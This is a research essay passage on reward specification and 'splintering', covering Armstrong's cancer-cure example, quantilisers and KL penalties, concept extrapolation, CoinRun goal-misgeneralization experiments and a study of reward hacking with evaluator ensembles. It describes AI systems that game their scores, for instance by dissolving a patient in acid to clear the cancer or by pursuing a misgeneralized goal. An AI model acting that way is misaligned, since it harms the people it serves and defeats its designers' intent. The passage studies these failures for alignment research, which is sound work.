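Limiting optimisation doesn't handle one of Armstrong's examples well. An AI has to cure cancer and is trained on operations in which surgeons cut out tumours with a scalpel. Each operation is scored by how few cancer cells remained. The AI can copy the surgeons, remove tumours much more effectively with a laser, or dissolve the patient in acid, which also gets rid of the cancer.

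No surgeon in the data used a laser or acid. Suppose a trusted distribution over actions gives each a probability of 1 in 1,000. A quantiliser that picks from the top 1% would use each on one patient in ten. A KL penalty on actions would make acid slightly more likely than the laser, because the two are equally unfamiliar and acid scores higher. Any method that selects actions only by score and familiarity, with higher scores preferred, cannot favour the laser over acid. If the distribution instead gives both a probability of zero, the AI keeps using the scalpel.

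Armstrong suggests looking at what happened to the patients afterwards. Patients whose operations scored well tended to survive, live for years and thank the surgeon. They also paid more tax and were more prone to dementia, because they lived longer. And they complained more about pain, since patients whose operations had failed had other things to complain about. An AI that improves the score while preserving this pattern will choose the laser, because acid kills the patients and so prevents all of these outcomes.

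But it would also preserve the parts of the pattern that nobody wants. It would cause some unnecessary pain, avoid reducing the risk of dementia, and prod patients to thank it and fill in their tax returns. Armstrong would have the AI ask people which features they care about and which ones it can change. If they say that a painless recovery is fine, the AI can reduce pain until this starts to break other connections. For example, it would stop before keeping someone drugged all day, because being free of pain would then no longer go with having a good life.

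People have to give this permission because the data doesn't contain it. In another of Armstrong's examples, an AI learns to drive from taxi journeys in which every passenger survived and every car was yellow. The AI can't learn from those journeys that the passengers' survival matters more than the car's color.

### A reward for familiar outcomes

In 2020, Armstrong proposed a formula for preserving features. An environment e gets a familiarity score of log Q(e), which is close to 0 if e is common and very negative if e is rare. He combined this with the training reward R as

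(max R − R(e)) × log Q(e)

where max R is the highest reward in the training environments.

This formula doesn't do what he wanted. If e reaches the maximum reward, the first factor is 0, so the product is 0 however strange e is. (If Q(e) is also 0, the logarithm is minus infinity and the product is undefined. Armstrong suggests putting a lower limit on the logarithm, which brings the product back to 0.) Environments with lower rewards get zero or less. The penalty therefore disappears in the environments an optimiser is trying to reach. The problem is worse if the AI exceeds the training maximum, because both factors are then negative. Their product is positive and increases as the environment gets stranger.

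Armstrong also mentions adding a penalty to the reward instead of multiplying. The simplest version is

R(e) + α log Q(e)

where α sets the strength of the penalty. (Adding a multiple of the product form wouldn't help, because that term also vanishes at the maximum.) The table compares the two forms on some made-up figures, with a maximum training score of 10.

| Treatment | Score | Probability of an outcome like this in the training data | Product form | Additive form, α = 0.5 |
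|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalpel | 8 | 1 in 10 | −4.6 | 6.8 |
| Laser | 9.5 | 1 in 100 | −2.3 | 7.2 |
| Acid | 10 | 1 in a billion | 0 | −0.4 |

The product form selects acid. The additive form selects the laser for any α between about 0.03 and 0.65, so the developers don't need to know the right α very precisely in this example.

The figures depend on the assumption that Q describes what happens to the patient and leaves out the instrument. If e also recorded the instrument, the laser would be about as improbable as the acid, and the AI would go back to the scalpel. Someone has to decide that outcomes matter here and instruments don't, which is already a judgement about V.

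The additive form is closely related to a KL penalty. Let P be the distribution over outcomes that the AI's policy produces, and let H(P) = −Σ P log P be its entropy, which measures how varied those outcomes are. Then

KL(P, Q) = −E[log Q] − H(P)

where the average is over P. Subtracting α times this from the average reward gives

E[R] − α KL(P, Q) = E[R + α log Q] + α H(P)

A KL penalty on outcomes is therefore the additive penalty plus a bonus for variety. If the AI in the table could divide its patients freely among the three treatments, then under the KL penalty with α = 0.5 it would use the laser on about two thirds of them, the scalpel on nearly all the rest, and acid on fewer than one in five million. Under the additive penalty, it would use the laser on everyone.

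The bonus also affects features unrelated to the score. Suppose 60% of successful patients in the data thanked the surgeon. The additive AI does best if all its patients thank it, while the KL version aims for 60%. Armstrong wanted to preserve the distribution of features, so the KL version seems closer to his intention than his own formula.

The two accounts nearly agree here. Laidlaw and colleagues also argued for penalising unfamiliar states as well as unfamiliar actions, though they preferred the χ² divergence to KL. The main difference is that Armstrong's AI then asks which features it may change, so that the penalty can eventually stop applying to pain and dementia.

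### Generating the candidates

Armstrong said on AXRP that one of the bigger challenges is having the right extension among the candidates, and that this is a bigger challenge than choosing it. Most machine learning systems produce only one candidate.

*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee et al.) describes a two-stage method for finding different interpretations of the same labelled data. Suppose the labelled pictures show only cows on grass and camels on sand. The first stage trains several classifiers that all get these pictures right but give different answers on unlabelled pictures, some of which show cows on sand. Ideally, one classifier learns to recognise the animal and another the background. In the second stage, a few labels for the new pictures are enough to choose between them.

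To make the classifiers differ, the method penalises mutual information, which measures how much one classifier's answer helps predict the other's. If half of the unlabelled pictures are mixed cases, such as cows on sand, the animal classifier's answer does not help predict the background classifier's, and the mutual information is 0. If only a tenth are mixed, the mutual information is about 0.53 bits out of a possible 1. The penalty may then favour a different pair of classifiers whose answers are less related, even if nobody would recognise the features they had learned.

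This is one reason to expect the results to depend on the unlabelled pictures. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* ("OOD" means out-of-distribution) reports that the best learning algorithm depends on the unlabelled data. In standard image tests, using the second-best algorithm reduced accuracy by up to 20 percentage points, and generating more candidates didn't solve the problem.

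Armstrong's company, Aligned AI, created a benchmark called HappyFaces from his example of smiling faces with captions. The labelled pictures follow that example, but the unlabelled ones include all four combinations of expression and caption. An algorithm has to produce one classifier for the expression and another for the caption.

A commenter pointed out that a naive way to do this is to sort the unlabelled pictures into four groups, find the two that match the labelled pictures, and give opposite labels to the other two, where the face and caption disagree. Doing this both ways round produces the two classifiers. But there are four ways to label the mixed groups, and the benchmark covers only two. "Happy" could also mean that the face and the caption are both happy, or that at least one of them is.

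Armstrong accepts that the number of candidates reflects a human judgement about which features are important. In another of his examples, each picture shows either a zero above a zero or a one above a one. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but every curve of every digit could also be used to tell the pictures apart. He thinks the unlabelled data shows which distinctions are useful. If the AI then sees many pictures of a zero above a one, it should separate top from bottom, but if it sees digits whose left and right halves don't match, it should separate left from right.

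### Experiments with CoinRun

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) found that when the coin was moved, the paper's CoinRun agent generally ignored it and still went to the right-hand end of the level.

The researchers also studied two parts of the agent separately: the actor, which chooses actions, and the critic, which estimates future reward. On 950 images, the critic's estimates were much higher at the end of the level, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. The researchers then made the end wall permeable. The critic's estimates were highest just before the wall, but the actor went through it all 114 times it got that far. So the critic had learned "be at the wall" and the actor had learned "move right", two different extensions of the same reward, neither of which involved the coin. Comparing the two parts would have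 revealed that they disagreed, but not which extension of the reward was correct.

In a maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line and then offered it a red line and a yellow gem. It went to the gem 89% of the time (n = 102). This was a mistake if the designers cared about shape but not if they cared about colour, and the training reward is consistent with either.

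When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels, the agent became much better at pursuing it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a separate paper that replicated the CoinRun failure, reports that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. But a designer who varies the training this way has to realise in advance that the coin's position matters.

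Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tried to solve the problem in *CoinRun* without giving the agent any rewards in the new levels. Their agent explored 50 levels with moved coins and recorded the first 50 timesteps of each. Aligned AI's Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation (ACE) compared these recordings with the rewarded and unrewarded situations from training and produced two candidate rewards, one for getting the coin and one for reaching the right-hand end. One version of the agent maximised the average of the two. For the other version, a person could look at one typical picture for each candidate and choose the coin reward. This second version then trained for 100,000 more timesteps in the new levels, using its own estimate of the chosen reward.

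They tested the agents on 50,000 other levels:

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Moves or jumps right at random | 55.50% |
| Standard trained agent | 59.13% |
| ACE, average of both candidates | 65.42% |
| ACE, candidate chosen by a person | 71.70% |

The first row shows how often an agent gets the coin by accident. The standard agent beat this rate by only 3.63 percentage points, and the agent with the chosen candidate beat it by 16.20.

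The agent with the chosen candidate had practised in levels with moved coins and the standard agent hadn't, which complicates the comparison. The practice was only 0.05% as long as the standard agent's original training, so it probably doesn't explain much of the difference. Armstrong and colleagues also saw their agent turn back for a coin in a level where the standard agent kept jumping against the end wall. This is good evidence that their agent had learned to pursue the coin, though it still missed more than a quarter of the coins. The experiment covered a single game, and outsiders can't easily repeat it because the algorithm is proprietary.

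Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) continue this work in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*. They argue that when a misleading feature matches the right one in every training example, the examples can't determine the correct generalisation.

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) applies a similar idea to language models. In its protocol, several AI judges score the same responses, and training then concentrates on the prompts where the judges disagree most. One control does the same amount of training without targeting disagreement. Another matches the initial scores, which helps separate the effect of disagreement from the effect of training on difficult prompts. Controls like these would have made the CoinRun result easier to interpret.

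### Will the right candidate be there?

In the CoinRun experiment, the researchers knew which candidate they were hoping to find, but Armstrong is optimistic about harder cases too. Suppose an AI learns from videos of happy people. The candidate that fits best is "make videos like these", but Armstrong expects an AI with a good model of the world to think of "make people happy" as well. He argued on AXRP that connecting the videos to real people is much easier than connecting them to stock prices or the moons of Jupiter. He called this a strong belief and said he hadn't proved it.

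*Concept Modulation Models* (2026) gives a theoretical reason for caution. Two models that make the same predictions for every observed attribute are guaranteed to agree about unobserved attributes only under assumptions that link the new attributes to the old ones. An AI's knowledge of the world might supply some of these links. For instance, an AI that knows how people make videos also knows that a filmed smile usually belongs to a real person. It is harder to see what would supply the links for the contented minds without continuity of experience, since people haven't decided whether such minds count as happy.

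### Asking, mixing and choosing

When the candidate rewards disagree, the simplest response is to ask a person to choose between them. This was easy in CoinRun because a person could compare two pictures. One of Armstrong's readers was cautiously optimistic about generating candidates and detecting conflicts, but much less sure what a future AI should do next, because its concepts might be too complicated to show in a picture. The designers could give the AI a motive to find out what people want and let it work out how to ask, but this check wouldn't protect them if the motive itself had gone wrong.

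Armstrong agrees that asking people is a stopgap for systems much less capable than humans. Later AIs would have to act conservatively or extrapolate what people would say under better conditions. Extrapolation doesn't fully answer the reader's point, because "better conditions" is another concept that could splinter.

Inverse reward design, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2017, is an extreme form of caution. The AI treats the training reward as evidence about the true reward, considers every reward function that could have produced it, and picks the plan with the highest worst-case score across all of them. Armstrong's proposal is similar, but he wants the AI to be cautious only when its reward splinters, and more cautious the more it splinters.

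He has also suggested adding the logarithms of the candidates. Suppose one unit of resources is enough for either 1,000 videos of happy people or one happy person, and the AI gives both candidates equal weight. An AI that maximises the average will make only videos. An AI that maximises log(videos) + log(happy people) will spend half its resources on each, because getting 1,000 times as many videos per unit only adds a constant to the total. The method works less well with more candidates. If there are 100 with equal weight and each needs separate resources, the right one gets 1% of the resources, so the AI also has to filter out silly candidates.

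In 2019, Armstrong argued that pursuing a mix of candidate rewards isn't always better than pursuing the most likely one. Suppose a robot can move between a left square and a right square. It assigns a 50.1% probability to being rewarded for time spent on the left and 49.9% to being rewarded for time on the right. Staying on the left forever has the highest expected reward, and moving back and forth wastes turns. A tiny difference in probability makes the robot ignore one candidate completely, which looks like Goodhart's law, but someone who cared only about the right square would have agreed to this policy before learning which candidate was more likely.

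The case for mixing is stronger when a compromise is available. Suppose another square earns 0.7 per turn if the left candidate is correct and 0.5 if the right one is. Its expected reward is about 0.60 per turn, compared with 0.501 for staying on the left. Diminishing returns have a similar effect. If n turns on the correct square are worth √n, ten turns on the left have an expected value of 1.58, while five on each side are worth 2.24, ignoring travel time. In both cases, an AI that maximises expected reward will find the compromise without additional caution.

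Caution becomes useful when the AI's probabilities are likely to be wrong in a particular direction. The right reward may be more complex than its rivals, so an AI that prefers simple hypotheses will give it too little weight. It may also be harder to satisfy, in which case the AI will put its effort into easier candidates. Armstrong thinks rescaling the rewards can deal with the second problem, but he considers the first probably the most important to solve, especially in the extreme case where the right reward isn't a candidate at all. This assumes the AI can't learn more about its reward. If it can, optimizing for the most likely candidate immediately is almost always worse than learning more first.

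Mixing also fails when the candidates are direct opposites. On AXRP, Daniel Filan imagined an AI that has learned that he wants a high bank balance. One candidate is that he always wants this, and another is that he wants it only until the Bitcoin blockchain reaches a certain length, after which he wants the balance to be as low as possible. Once the blockchain is that long, any change in the balance that raises the reward under one candidate lowers it under the other.

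Armstrong replied that conservative mixing is a placeholder for a better method. A real wish for such a reversal should show up somewhere in a person's behaviour, and most people would say they don't want their values to flip for no reason. He also expected odd candidates to cancel out, since a candidate in which the balance stops mattering is no more plausible than one in which it matters twice as much.

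The cancellation works for averages but not for every kind of caution. Let x be the bank balance, so the two candidates are x and −x. If the AI gives the reversal a probability of 1%, the weighted average is 0.98x, and the AI would still try to raise the balance. But the worst case of x and −x is highest when x is 0, so an AI that follows inverse reward design would empty the account. More cautious rules therefore depend more on excluding absurd candidates beforehand.

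### When the accounts predict different results

Collecting more training data of the same kind is a remedy that can distinguish the two accounts. If the failure comes from noise or from too simple a model, more data should help. The farmer who fitted a straight line to the harvests would eventually notice the curve, even without seeing any fields with more nitrogen. If the reward has splintered because two features always occur together, more of the same data can't separate them. CoinRun fits this second case. In Armstrong and colleagues' experiment, the standard agent trained on 100,000 levels and still ignored the coin, whereas Langosco and colleagues found that a small share of levels with moved coins made a large difference.

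The accounts also differ on whether optimising less would help. A police AI that uses the old definition of death will arrest transplant surgeons however little it optimises, because it counts every stopped heart as a death. One could test the two accounts in CoinRun by running agents from different stages of training on levels with moved coins. If the failure is extremal Goodhart, the share of coins they collect should rise and then fall as training continues, so stopping early would help. If the reward has splintered, the share should stay close to what an agent gets by accident. The standard agent's final score of 59.13% fits the splintering prediction, but it doesn't rule out a better score earlier in training.

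Checking for disagreement should help with splintering but can miss a pure Goodhart failure. Unless happiness and beauty always went together in the past, the instruction to maximise happiness in Neth's example has only one natural meaning, so the AI finds nothing to ask about. If the world starts with 3 units of each, maximising happiness lowers V from 6 to 4.25. If the AI instead stops as soon as more happiness would reduce beauty, V rises to 6.58, just below the maximum of 6.64.
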